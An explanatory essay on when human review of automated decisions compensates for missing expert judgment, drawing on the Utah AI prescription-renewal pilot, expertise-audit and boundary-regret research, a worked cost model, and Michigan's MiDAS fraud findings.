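# Human review, full autonomy and the cost of missing expert judgment in automated decisions

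## What expert judgment is, and what it means for a person to review a decision

Automated decision systems are computer systems that make decisions people used to make, with little or no human involvement in each case. Public agencies use them to assess benefit claims, companies use them to screen job applicants and approve credit, and Utah is testing one that renews prescriptions. Some rely on machine learning and others follow fixed rules, but all of them work from data and instructions that their builders supplied. People who practise in the field often know things that the data and instructions leave out. A common safeguard is to have a person check each decision before it takes effect. The reasoning is that gaps in the system's knowledge do less harm when the person checking has the knowledge it lacks.

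In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example of a person knowing something that a model doesn't include. A formula predicts that a certain man will go to the cinema, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. However accurate the formula is on average, the observer has the better prediction for this man on this evening. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) points out that business forecasters are in the same situation when they know of a supply shortage or a planned promotion, provided the model doesn't already include it. If the model already includes the promotion, a forecaster who adjusts for it counts it twice.

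Expert judgment is what a competent practitioner would bring to a case, including facts outside the data, unwritten rules and a sense of what matters. A knowledge gap is a piece of expert judgment that an automated system lacks. The definition of expert judgment is deliberately broad because much of what practitioners know about a case takes no training to notice, like the plaster cast that Meehl's observer sees.

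### Facts, unwritten rules and purposes

Medicine has many cases like the broken leg, in which a system lacks a fact that matters. The company Doctronic runs the Utah prescription system under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. The drugs it may renew include the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. Smith, the chair of the state's medical board, pointed out in a report by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that blood thinners can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. A system can apply every guideline on these drugs correctly and still renew the wrong prescription if it lacks a fact the guideline depends on, such as a new ulcer.

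Other gaps are rules or norms that nobody wrote down. Some could be stated in a sentence. For example, a benefits caseworker may know that a local cannery pays its seasonal staff a month late, so an October payslip is for work done in September. The eligibility software lacks this rule only because nobody thought to add it. Other norms can't be put into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called such knowledge tacit, and *The Tacit Dimension* starts from his observation that "we can know more than we can tell".

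Polanyi described the mechanism earlier, in *Tacit Knowing* (1962). People who recognise a face attend to the whole face while relying on details they could not list. They recognise it at a glance, even though any description of it would fit millions of other people. Similarly, medical students can read the symptoms of a disease in a textbook, but they cannot use that knowledge until they have practised applying it at the bedside under a teacher. Polanyi accepted that analysis can identify some of the hidden details, as motion studies do for physical skills, but he thought such analysis was always incomplete. A system built only from what experts can state will therefore lack some of the knowledge they use.

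Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure that part. They gathered 317 million human judgments on 2.8 million texts in seven fields: which papers a conference accepted, which code changes a project took in, which stories readers voted up. They then divided the preference for a text X into four terms:

P(X) = V(X) + A(X) + T(X) + ε(X)

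V is what a computer program can check, A is what a written criterion can capture, T is the shared preference that neither can capture, and ε is noise and personal taste. For a much-cited academic paper, reproducible experiments would belong to V, a comparison with suitable baselines to A, and elegant presentation to T. To estimate T, the researchers compared a model limited to programs and written criteria with a model trained on the texts and the verdicts. The second model predicted more of the preference in every field. Programs and criteria accounted for at least 85 percent of the preference in software, mathematics, journalism and law, but for only 61 to 85 percent in humour, creative writing and peer review.

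Spangher and colleagues do not claim to have shown that the remainder is tacit knowledge in Polanyi's sense, and judging a short story is different from making a correct decision about a patient. The percentages therefore do not carry over to medicine or public benefits. The comparison still shows that a system may be able to learn a norm from examples even if nobody has managed to write it down. An unwritten rule leaves a gap in the system's knowledge only if the system has been given neither the rule nor enough examples of people following it.

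A system can also have the facts and the rules and work from a wrong idea of what the decision is for. Doctronic's proposal describes refills as largely routine and administrative. Smith described them differently: "Just because something was prescribed before does not mean it's appropriate now." On the administrative view, the task is to confirm that a doctor prescribed the drug and that the request is in order. On Smith's view, it is to decide whether the drug suits the patient today. The two questions can have different answers on the same record, and more data will not reconcile them. (Doctronic's actual procedure goes well beyond checking paperwork. It includes questions about side effects, interactions and new medical events.)

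### Known and unknown gaps

A known gap is one that the system can recognise in the case it is handling. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), an EU data protection authority, gives an example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). An automated welfare system finds that a claimant's income records conflict with the income the claimant declared. The system cannot tell which figure is right, but it can escalate the case, which means passing it to a person instead of deciding it. The Utah agreement requires escalation in several situations. For instance, a renewal goes to a doctor if a national prescription database shows a newer prescription with a different dose.

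An unknown gap leaves no sign that the system could detect. The patient with the ulcer may answer every question without mentioning it, so the record looks like that of any other patient who takes a blood thinner. The EDPS cites a fatal crash in 2016 in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky. A system cannot warn the driver about an obstacle it has not detected. The EDPS adds that even a system that registers high uncertainty may continue if its designers gave it no way to hand over the case.

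Whether a gap is known or unknown depends partly on how the system is designed. When an intake form never mentions ulcers, the patient's ulcer is an unknown gap. If the form has a required question about ulcers and the patient skips it, the system can detect the blank answer and escalate it.

### Who counts as a reviewer, and when the review happens

A reviewer is a person who sees a proposed decision or action and can change or stop it. When the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020, it set up an external advisory group. According to the EDPS, the group could not change how Ofqual applied the algorithm, so by this definition its members were not reviewers. A reviewer looks at particular decisions, unlike an auditor who examines a system before anyone uses it.

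*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to three fields that gave the human different jobs. In aviation, the person is there to prevent unintended harm. In debates on autonomous weapons, the person authorises consequential actions, and in machine learning, the person gives feedback that developers use for further training. In the phrase's strict sense, which is closest to the weapons debate, nothing takes effect until a person has approved it.

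The Utah pilot shows how much the review arrangement matters, because the agreement moves one system through several arrangements. For example, a patient who has used apixaban for years might have developed a stomach ulcer since the last appointment but not mention it during the system's medical assessment. The system would then find no problem and propose a 90-day renewal.

The pilot's first phase, which covers 250 patients, has a human in the loop, a licensed physician who reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. A physician who knows about the ulcer, or who phones the patient and asks, can stop the prescription before the patient takes any tablets. A physician who reads only the history that the system collected is missing the same fact as the system and will probably approve the renewal. Seven months into the pilot, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill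 pilot program in Utah* reported that it was still in this phase. Over the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. When they did not agree, they asked for more information and a second physician looked at the case. Either the first or the second physician found the renewal appropriate 97 percent of the time, based on the information the system had gathered. These figures measure agreement, not the catch rate, which is the share of the system's wrong decisions that the reviewer stops or corrects. A renewal that both physicians approved without knowing about an ulcer would count as a success.

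Under supervision with the power to interrupt, the system acts unless someone stops it. This reverses the default of the first phase, in which a renewal waits until a doctor acts. Utah's pharmacists are in roughly the supervisor's position throughout the pilot. Each renewal reaches them labeled as AI-generated, and they may refer any of them to a Doctronic physician. A pharmacist who has just sold the patient a remedy for stomach pain might well do so, but one with no such clue will fill the prescription.

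In the second phase, which covers the next 1,000 patients, the system sends renewals straight to the pharmacy and physicians review every one afterwards. (Fierce Healthcare describes this phase as a check on 10 percent of cases, but the signed agreement requires all of them.) The Utah Department of Commerce wrote in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the review must follow soon after the prescription is issued. The delay matters greatly to this patient, because a physician who learns of the ulcer a week later can tell the patient to stop taking the tablets but cannot undo any bleeding they have already caused. Late review can still serve as part of the correction channel, the route by which someone who knows better can change a decision and the system's owners can learn that it was wrong. If the physician's finding leads Doctronic to add a question about ulcers, later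 patients will benefit.

Full autonomy means that decisions take effect without a person reviewing each one. The third phase comes close to this. Physicians will read a monthly sample of 5 to 10 percent of renewals, which the department calls semi-autonomous operation, but no physician will review the rest. If a patient renews four times in a year and the sampling is random, the chance that a physician sees at least one of those renewals is between 19 and 34 percent. Patients can still ask for a physician, pharmacists can still refer a renewal, and the agreement limits the number of renewals without a visit to a clinician. However, none of these protections is certain to reveal the ulcer before it bleeds.

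If the patient had mentioned the ulcer, the arrangement would have mattered much less. The system must escalate clinically complex cases and those with conflicting information in every phase, so the renewal should have gone to a physician whether or not one was due to review it.

### The argument in six premises

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Department of Commerce declined, saying the programme was already operating safely because a licensed physician was reviewing every refill decision. Its reasoning is one case of the general claim that missing expert judgment matters less when a human reviews the decision. That claim rests on six premises.

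1. The missing knowledge would change the action. If a physician who knew about the ulcer would renew the prescription anyway, the gap costs nothing in this case, and a reviewer has nothing to correct.

2. The reviewer has the knowledge, or can get it in the course of the review. Where the reviewer lacks it too, the two have a shared gap.

3. The reviewer notices that the knowledge bears on the case. A physician may know of the ulcer and still approve the renewal without thinking of it, whether through automation complacency (reduced checking of a system that is usually right) or automation bias (following its suggestion against other available evidence).

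4. The reviewer can act in time, and does. This takes authority and a decision that is still open to change, as well as the willingness to disagree with the system.

5. Corrections outweigh wrong overrides. A wrong override is a correct decision that the reviewer changes for the worse, for example by stopping a blood thinner that a patient needs to prevent a stroke. A reviewer who catches many errors may still do harm on balance by introducing others.

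6. Nothing else does the same work once the reviewer is gone. If an automatic check or an alert pharmacist would stop the same prescriptions, taking the physician out of the process changes little, and the gap is no more dangerous under full autonomy than it was under review.

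## When missing knowledge changes a decision, and what a reviewer is worth

The first premise, that the missing knowledge would change the action, holds only if the expert knows something relevant that the system's data don't contain and that knowledge makes a different action the right one. Researchers have a statistical test for the first condition. The second depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is, and an expert can pass the test even when the knowledge would never change the action.

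### Testing whether experts add information

An algorithm can be far more accurate than an expert overall and still lack something the expert knows, so comparing their accuracy doesn't show whether knowledge is missing. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *Auditing for Human Expertise* with a simple model in which an outcome depends on two quantities, one in the records and one that only the expert sees. The algorithm uses the recorded quantity precisely. The expert uses both quantities but registers only whether each is high or low, and adds some random error.

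Their test therefore compares cases that look the same in the records. Let X be the recorded data on a case, Y the outcome and Ŷ the expert's prediction. If the expert adds nothing to the records, then Ŷ says nothing about Y once X is known:

Y ⊥ Ŷ | X

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and the bar means "given". To test this hypothesis, the researchers pair cases with identical or nearly identical records. For each pair, they toss a coin to decide whether to swap the expert's two predictions, then recompute the total error. They repeat this many times. If the expert adds nothing, the swapped predictions should do about as well as the real ones. If the real predictions beat nearly all the swapped versions, the expert must be using something outside the records.

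Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three emergency departments with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. A physician had to decide whether to admit each patient. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure, estimates the risk from nine items such as blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin. It leaves out whether the patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely and may not appear in the patient's record. The researchers treated each admission as a prediction that the patient would need urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, die within 30 days, or go home and have to come back within 30 days.

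The physicians' decisions were right for 55 percent of patients, while a rule of admitting everyone who scored above 1 was right for 60 percent and missed only slightly more of the patients who needed care. But the test suggests that the physicians used relevant information beyond the score's nine items. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical scores on all nine, swapping the physicians' decisions made the result worse in 42 pairs and better in 2. If the physicians had nothing to add, those two numbers would have been roughly equal.

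The physicians therefore knew something that no algorithm could extract from those nine items. An algorithm that also had a medication list might recover part of it. The swap made no difference in the other 956 pairs, in many of them probably because the physicians admitted 86 percent of all patients. If they admitted both patients in a pair, the results could not show what they knew about either one.

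In a follow-up, *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024), Alur, Raghavan and Shah looked for the cases in which experts help most. They compared how well radiologists and eight leading algorithms detected atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung, on 500 chest X-rays. Overall, the radiologists and the algorithms performed about equally well. However, all eight algorithms labelled 148 patients as having the condition, and within this group they could not tell the sick from the healthy. One radiologist correctly cleared 42.9 percent of the healthy patients in the group, but also cleared 16 percent of the sick ones, all of whom the algorithms had caught. Whether the radiologist's knowledge leads to better decisions depends on how much worse it is to miss a collapsed lung than to follow up a healthy patient.

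### Boundary regret

Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, turn this dependence into an objection to expertise audits. With two possible actions, there is some probability at which the better action changes from one to the other. Information that moves the estimate without crossing that line improves the prediction and leaves the decision as it was. They call the quantity that matters boundary regret, the expected loss from keeping the system's original action after hearing from the reviewer:

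BR(x, h) = V(b′) − R(a, b′)

Here x is the case as the system sees it, and h is the information the reviewer adds. The action a looked best on the system's information alone, and b′ is the belief about the case once the reviewer's information is included. R(a, b′) is the expected reward from taking a under that belief, and V(b′) is the expected reward from the best action under b′. If a is still the best action, the two terms are equal and boundary regret is zero.

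Shah and colleagues prove that the value of consulting a reviewer equals the average boundary regret over everything the reviewer might report. The possible beliefs after a review average out to the belief before it, so always keeping the original action has the same expected value with or without a review. Any gain must therefore come from cases in which the review changes the action. Economists have long known this identity in other forms, and the paper's contribution is to use it for auditing human review.

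Consider an example with invented numbers. A system must either renew a patient's blood thinner or hold the prescription, and the only unknown is whether the patient has an ulcer. Renewing is worth 1 if there is no ulcer, holding is worth 5 if there is one, and either mistake is worth 0. If the probability of an ulcer is p, holding is better when 5p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above 1/6 (about 17 percent). The system estimates p at 4 percent, which gives renewing an expected value of 0.96 and holding 0.20, so it renews.

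Now a physician phones each patient and asks about stomach pain. One patient in ten reports some, and 13 percent of those patients have an ulcer, compared with 3 percent of the rest. Reporting pain more than triples a patient's estimated risk, and an expertise audit with enough data would detect that increase. But the physician still renews, because at 13 percent risk renewing is worth 0.87 and holding only 0.65. Boundary regret is zero for every patient, so the calls have no value.

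A second physician asks better questions. One patient in ten still raises concern, but 31 percent of those patients have an ulcer, compared with 1 percent of the rest. At a 31 percent chance of an ulcer, renewing is worth 0.69 and holding is worth 1.55, so the boundary regret is 0.86. Since one patient in ten raises concern, the call is worth 0.086 per patient.

The first physician's calls would also become valuable if ulcers mattered more. If correctly holding a prescription were worth 9 instead of 5, the threshold for holding would drop to 10 percent, and a patient at 13 percent would be above it. Boundary regret would be 0.30 for that patient, or 0.03 averaged over all patients, even though the physician's knowledge would be unchanged.

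### The chest X-ray experiment

Shah and colleagues tested the idea on 500 chest X-rays, using an existing image classifier and five board-certified radiologists. Each radiologist judged five conditions, giving 25 reader-task pairs. The majority verdict of the other four radiologists served as the correct answer. For each held-out image, the researchers estimated how much the radiologist's reading improved the predicted probability of disease and how much boundary regret it produced. They calculated the correlation between the two under three reward schemes.

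| Reward scheme | Probability at which the action changes | Average correlation between predictive gain and boundary regret | Pairs with any boundary regret | Strongest disagreements with zero boundary regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of correct decision count equally | 1/2 | +0.477 | 25 of 25 | 11.2% |
| Detecting disease counts five times as much | 1/6 | −0.051 | 25 of 25 | 28.3% |
| Clearing a healthy patient counts five times as much | 5/6 | −0.112 | 7 of 25 | 97.4% |

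The classifier, the radiologists and the images were the same in every row. Under the first scheme, many of the classifier's estimates fall near the line, so a radiologist's opinion often changes the action. Under the third, few estimates are near the line, so the recommended action would almost always stay the same even if a radiologist disagreed strongly with the classifier.

The negative correlation in the third row is weak evidence by itself because it averages only seven pairs. The share of disagreements with no boundary regret is stronger evidence. The third scheme also treats a false alarm as worse than a missed disease, which is normally the reverse of the priority in medical screening. The second scheme is closer to ordinary practice, and under it more than 70 percent of the strongest disagreements had decision value. When the researchers repeated the analysis with six versions of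 the classifier and eight radiologists, the correlation under the second scheme rose to +0.196. According to the paper's abstract, the gap between knowledge and decision value is widest in high-stakes clinical and operational work. The results support that much more strongly when false alarms are treated as the worse mistake than when missed diseases are.

The distinction matters when reviewers are scarce. When radiologists could look at only 10 percent of the images and both kinds of correct decision counted equally, choosing the images with the highest expected boundary regret raised the average reward per image by 0.088. Choosing those where the radiologist was expected to add the most predictive information raised it by 0.046, barely more than the 0.039 from choosing at random. Under the third scheme, no practical method of choosing gained more than about 0.003.

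### When a small piece of knowledge still matters

Knowledge with no decision value today can still matter when it is combined with other evidence. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A physician and an AI system each detect 70 percent of cases and each raise a false alarm for 1 percent of healthy people. A flag from either one alone raises the probability of disease to only 6.5 percent, which may be too low to justify treatment. If both flag the same patient, and their errors are independent, the probability is 83.1 percent. Assessed alone, the physician's judgment would appear to have almost no decision value. Boundary regret handles this correctly because it starts from the system's current estimates, so the value of a reviewer's knowledge can change whenever the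 system does.

The value of expert knowledge also depends on which actions are available. Shah and colleagues assume a fixed list, but a reviewer can often do something the system was not built to do. In the ulcer example, suppose the first physician can order a test before deciding, and that testing is worth 0.8 for a healthy patient and 4 for one with an ulcer. When the chance of an ulcer is 4 percent, renewing is still best. At 13 percent, testing is worth about 1.22 and renewing 0.87, so the phone call that was worth nothing without the option to test now changes what happens to one patient in ten. If a system can only approve or refuse, some expert knowledge will look useless because the system offers no suitable way to act on it.

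Boundary regret is also an upper limit that actual reviewers will usually fall short of. It measures what a reviewer's information would be worth if someone drew it out correctly, combined it with the system's estimate and acted on the result. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, calculate a similar best case, the extra payoff that a perfectly rational decision-maker could get by seeing people's decisions as well as the AI's predictions.

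### Decisions that change the outcome

The X-ray studies can assess radiologists more easily because a radiologist's reading doesn't affect whether the lung has collapsed. Most reviewers make decisions that can change the outcome. If a physician stops a blood thinner and the patient does not bleed, the record doesn't show whether the physician prevented a haemorrhage or took a useful drug from someone who would not have bled anyway.

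*Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem at Georgia State University, where software flagged students at risk and advisors decided how to help them. In one case, a student told an advisor about a medical condition that made it hard to walk long distances, which the administrative data did not record. The advisor worked out a timetable with classrooms close together, and the student earned high grades that semester.

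The researchers call an action expertly targeted if it improves the student's outcome, the advisor chose it because of a circumstance missing from the algorithm's data, and it helps more because of that circumstance than it would have otherwise. The third condition rules out a course in which everyone gets top marks. They prove that nobody can establish all three conditions from observational data alone, meaning records of the algorithm's data, the advisor's actions and the students' outcomes. To do so, they construct two causal models that generate the same records. Advisors target their actions expertly in only one of the models, so nobody can tell from the records which model is true.

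Schechtman and colleagues could still adapt the test by Alur and colleagues to look for actions that might qualify. They analysed 424 students, 3,507 meetings and 20 types of action. Five types were linked to later grades or enrolment in ways the recorded data could not explain. The researchers describe the 5,615 actions of these five types, 67 percent of the 8,385 total, as potentially expertly targeted.

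The word "potentially" matters because these associations don't establish whether the advice helped. Three of the five types, including correcting a student's schedule, were associated with worse outcomes. Advisors may have recognised and helped students in trouble who still did worse than average, or the advice may have done harm. Recommending a schedule was associated with staying enrolled, but students who already plan to come back are the most likely to ask for one. The advisors' written notes show them using information about students' finances, health and career plans, which supports the second condition but leaves the first and third open.

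Random assignment can resolve this if it varies whether expert judgment is used. The Georgia State data came from a randomised trial in which the advising programme raised the graduation rate. However, the trial assigned students to the whole programme, with its alerts, degree plans and specially trained advisors. To isolate the effect of the advisors' judgment, a trial would have to give some flagged students the help an advisor chose and others a standard response. A review process needs the same kind of comparison, because a count of how often reviewers intervened, even with good outcomes afterwards, does not show how many bad outcomes they prevented.

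### A simple cost model

The model below combines the premises in one calculation. It is an illustration, and the figures in it are invented. Let g be the share of cases in which a knowledge gap changes the right action, and L the loss in each of those cases. With no reviewer, the average loss per case is:

gL

Let k, d and t be the chances that a reviewer has the missing knowledge, notices that it matters and acts in time, each one assuming that the step before it succeeded. Their product, kdt, is the catch rate. The reviewer also wrongly overrides a share h of the cases that the system had right, at a loss of M each, and every review costs c. The average loss per case with a reviewer is then:

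gL(1 − kdt) + (1 − g)hM + c

This example covers 10,000 cases. Missing knowledge changes the right action in 2 percent of them, at a loss of $5,000 each. The reviewer has the missing knowledge 80 percent of the time, notices 40 percent of the time that it matters, and acts in time 90 percent of the time. The wrong-override rate is 1 percent, each wrong override costs $500, and each review costs $10. Only the chance of noticing differs in the last column of the table.

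| | No review | Reviewer notices 40% | Reviewer notices 14% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap cases that get through | 200 | 142 | 180 |
| Loss from those cases | $1,000,000 | $712,000 | $899,200 |
| Loss from wrong overrides | $0 | $49,000 | $49,000 |
| Cost of reviewing | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Total | $1,000,000 | $861,000 | $1,048,200 |

In the middle column, review saves $139,000. The catch rate is just under 29 percent, even though the reviewer usually has the knowledge and nearly always acts on it. The catch rate is the product of three chances, so it can't be higher than the lowest of them. Even if each step succeeded 80 percent of the time, about half of the errors would still get through.

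In the last column, review costs about $48,000 more than it saves. It breaks even when the chance of noticing is about 21 percent, and the measured catch rates in later sections can help show whether real reviewers reach that level. The last column also shows why the claim that missing judgment matters less when a human reviews is ambiguous. The gaps cause about $100,000 less damage there than they would with no reviewer, but the organisation is still worse off because wrong overrides and the reviewers' time cost more than that.

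By the same equations, a review with a 40 percent chance of noticing the gap is worthwhile if it costs no more than $23.90 per case. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) makes a similar calculation for payment fraud, weighing the cost of reviews against the fraud that automation would let through and the legitimate payments it would block. The break-even cost falls as the system improves. If the share of gap cases drops from 2 percent to just over 1 percent and everything else in the example stays the same, review no longer pays for itself, although each remaining gap is as harmful as before.

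### Reviewing some cases instead of all

The example assumes that someone reviews every case, which is rarely the best use of reviewers. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves that, when the number of reviews is limited, the lowest-cost policy is to send reviewers the cases where review is expected to save the most, so each additional review has an expected saving no larger than the one before.

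Suppose half of the gaps are in 1,000 of the 10,000 cases, and the system's owners can identify those 1,000. If a reviewer has a 40 percent chance of noticing a gap, reviewing only those cases saves $129,500 overall, nearly as much as reviewing everything, for a tenth of the work. If the chance is 14 percent, reviewing everything loses money, but reviewing the selected cases still saves about $36,000.

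This works only if the owners can tell which cases to select. The 148 X-rays on which all eight algorithms agreed are an encouraging example, because they could be picked out in advance from the algorithms' outputs alone. A case with an unknown gap, such as the unmentioned ulcer, would probably not be selected.

### What the model leaves out

The model's most serious simplification is to treat the chance of noticing as independent of how often the system is wrong. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who decides how long to check each piece of work, given how likely it is to contain an error. In his example, finding an error takes an average of 5 minutes of checking, fixing one takes 10 minutes, and dealing with one that gets through takes 600. Below an error rate of about 0.85 percent, checking isn't worth the time. Above it, the worker checks less as the system gets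 better. By his formula, if the error rate falls from 2 percent to 1 percent, the best checking time drops from about 4.3 minutes to 0.8, and the chance of finding an error that is there drops from 58 percent to 15 percent. The better system saves time, but 0.85 percent of the work goes out with an error in both cases.

That worker is rational and knows the true error rate. A worker who overestimates the system's reliability will check even less. In the cost model, lowering g will therefore often lower d as well, and a catch rate estimated in a system's early months may be too high once reviewers have come to expect good work.

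The cost of a review also varies with the number of cases. Ten dollars a case might be realistic for 10,000 cases but impossible for 10 million, when there are too few qualified reviewers or decisions have to wait in a queue. *Some Simple Economics of AGI (2026)* argues that automated work can grow with computing power while human oversight cannot, so the share of that work people can verify shrinks towards zero. Delays can also harm people, as when a patient runs out of tablets because a prescription renewal sits in a queue for a week.

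*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives an even simpler rule, under which a person should review a field in a document if the expected loss from accepting it exceeds the cost of review plus the expected loss from errors that remain. It notes that a practical version might need to allow for differences in reviewers' skill, errors that the system and the reviewer share, queueing delays and mistakes introduced during review. The cost model here adds only the last of these. It uses one value of k for every gap, although a reviewer may know nearly everything about one kind of gap and nothing about another.

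The model also works with averages, so two hundred errors at $5,000 each count the same as one error at $1 million. A hospital or benefits agency may reasonably care more about preventing the single large error. The model also leaves out what the system's owners might learn from a reviewer's corrections, and any reason to involve a person other than reducing losses, such as having someone accountable for the decision.

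Finally, the figure for full autonomy leaves out anything else that might stop the error, such as an alert pharmacist in Utah. If pharmacists and automatic checks would stop half of the 200 harmful decisions anyway, and the physician is as likely to catch those as the rest, the physician prevents only half as much loss. In the example with a 40 percent chance of noticing, the review would then cost slightly more than it saved.

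## Whether the reviewer knows what the system does not

Knowledge that would change a decision helps only if the reviewer has it or can get it. Two US public systems show how much it matters that reviewers have information from a source other than the software. Fraud investigators in Michigan often relied on the same faulty wage estimates as their agency's software. Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, knew what callers had reported and could open families' records, and they often disregarded risk scores that were wrong.

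### Michigan's fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to identify benefit fraud and impose penalties. In *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, Carr traces the project to the 2008 financial crisis. By 2010 the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion, and the state's auditor found that it might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments. Many people the system wrongly accused had their wages garnished or lost their homes. In January 2024, a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 of them.

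MiDAS followed fixed rules, which a federal court called "logic trees" in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020). The software flagged a claim, sent out a questionnaire, decided whether there had been fraud and began collecting the money. Staff could take over at any stage except the one that generated the questionnaire, so only some findings involved a person.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) covers the agency's later review of 62,784 fraud findings that claimants had not appealed. The agency reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 findings that the software had made alone and 44 percent of the 22,589 that had gone to an investigator.

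Two gaps explain most of the reversals. One was a missing fact, namely which weeks a person had worked. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency spread the total evenly over all 13 weeks. Suppose a woman earns $1,300 a week for five weeks, loses her job and claims benefits for the rest of the quarter. Her wages come to $6,500, which is $500 for each of the 13 weeks. She now appears to have earned $500 in every week for which she truthfully reported nothing. (Australia's Robodebt scheme averaged annual income over fortnights in much the same way.)

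MiDAS also could not determine intent. People who receive too much by mistake may have to pay it back, but they have not committed fraud. In most of the cases it reversed, the agency concluded that claimants had been overpaid but had not meant to cheat. According to Justia's summary of *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), failing to return the questionnaire or choosing certain multiple-choice answers led to a fraud finding.

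Northern Express (2025) describes a claimant named Martin whose part-time job paid her every two weeks. She reported half of each payment as each week's income. Her employer reported what she had actually earned each week, and the software treated the mismatch as fraud. Martin needed a year and a half to clear her name, although a caseworker who phoned her could probably have had the explanation within minutes.

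Many accounts of the case give a higher error rate of 93 percent. That figure comes from a first batch of 22,427 findings that the software had made alone, which FOX 17 (2016) reported on after the agency had finished reviewing them. If the batch is part of the later total of 40,195, the agency reversed about three-quarters of the remaining computer-only findings, which brought the overall rate down to 85 percent.

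| Findings the agency reviewed | Number | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| First batch, software alone (2016) | 22,427 | 93% |
| Interim count, some staff involvement (May 2017) | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| Final count, software alone (August 2017) | 40,195 | 85% |
| Final count, referred to an investigator (August 2017) | 22,589 | 44% |

### A gap that the investigators shared

Investigators could get information that was unavailable to MiDAS. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) describes the staff-handled cases as including contact with the claimant, so someone like Martin would have had a chance to explain. But a conversation about intent would not lead an investigator to correct a wage figure they had no reason to doubt.

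The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives an interim count of the reasons for 6,872 reversals among the staff-handled findings. In 72 percent of them, or about 4,950 cases, the reason was that the agency had originally averaged wages over a quarter. Those cases made up roughly a third of all the staff-handled findings it had reviewed by then.

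Neither the software nor an investigator could tell which weeks a claimant had worked without weekly figures from the employer. Even during the 2017 review, the agency often struggled to get these figures. Averaging was the agency's own practice until the US Department of Labor disallowed it, so an investigator who followed the practice correctly would have reproduced the software's error.

Adding reviewers helps little when they all lack the same information. If two reviewers each lack a necessary fact in 20 percent of cases, independently of each other, both lack it in only 4 percent. But if they lack it because it is missing from the file they both rely on, both lack it in the full 20 percent.

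Other reversals depended on information that was easier to get. In 15 percent of them, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new. In another 7.5 percent, it used information that had arrived after the original decision. A reviewer's access to the missing knowledge can therefore depend on whether the job includes time to ask for it and wait for an answer.

An earlier exercise suggests that staff could correct many of the software's findings when told to look again. In 2015 the agency withdrew 8,500 cases waiting for a hearing before a judge and had staff review them instead. FOX 17 (2015) reported that staff had upheld the fraud finding in only 582 of the first 7,328 cases, about 8 percent. Cases that people contest may be weaker than average, so the same staff might have upheld more in an ordinary sample.

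### Why 44 percent is not a catch rate

The fall from 85 percent to 44 percent may reflect existing differences between the two groups of cases as well as any help from the investigators, because claims were not assigned to investigators at random. If the claims that reached them had stronger evidence of fraud, fewer of the findings would have been wrong even if the investigators had contributed nothing.

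The review also left out 4,955 cases that claimants had resolved through appeals. Appeals often bring out facts that the agency never had, so leaving these cases out could change either percentage. A reversal also doesn't prove that the claimant was innocent. The agency reversed findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and some of those claimants may have concealed earnings.

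The most important limit is that the review looked only at fraud findings, so the figures leave out cases where an investigator correctly cleared a claimant. Suppose investigators receive 100 flagged claims, 44 of them wrongly flagged, and confirm every one as fraud. A later review would reverse 44 percent of the findings, and the investigators would have caught none of the wrong flags.

Now suppose that 85 percent of the claims the investigators receive are wrongly flagged, the same share as among the software's own findings, and that the investigators never clear anyone who is guilty. For 44 percent of the remaining findings to be wrong, they must have cleared about 86 percent of the wrongly flagged claims. The published figure fits both cases, so it cannot show whether the investigators were useless or very good.

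The evidence of a shared gap is much stronger because it doesn't depend on comparing the two groups. However many errors the investigators caught, thousands of findings based on averaged wages stood until the agency changed its practice, even though staff had handled them.

### Wrong risk scores in Allegheny County

Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline offers a better test of reviewers' knowledge, because researchers could compare the scores workers saw with the scores they should have seen. When someone reports possible abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether the county should investigate. In August 2016, the county gave workers a tool that estimates the risk to each child from administrative records, including past welfare cases, criminal justice involvement and behavioural health.

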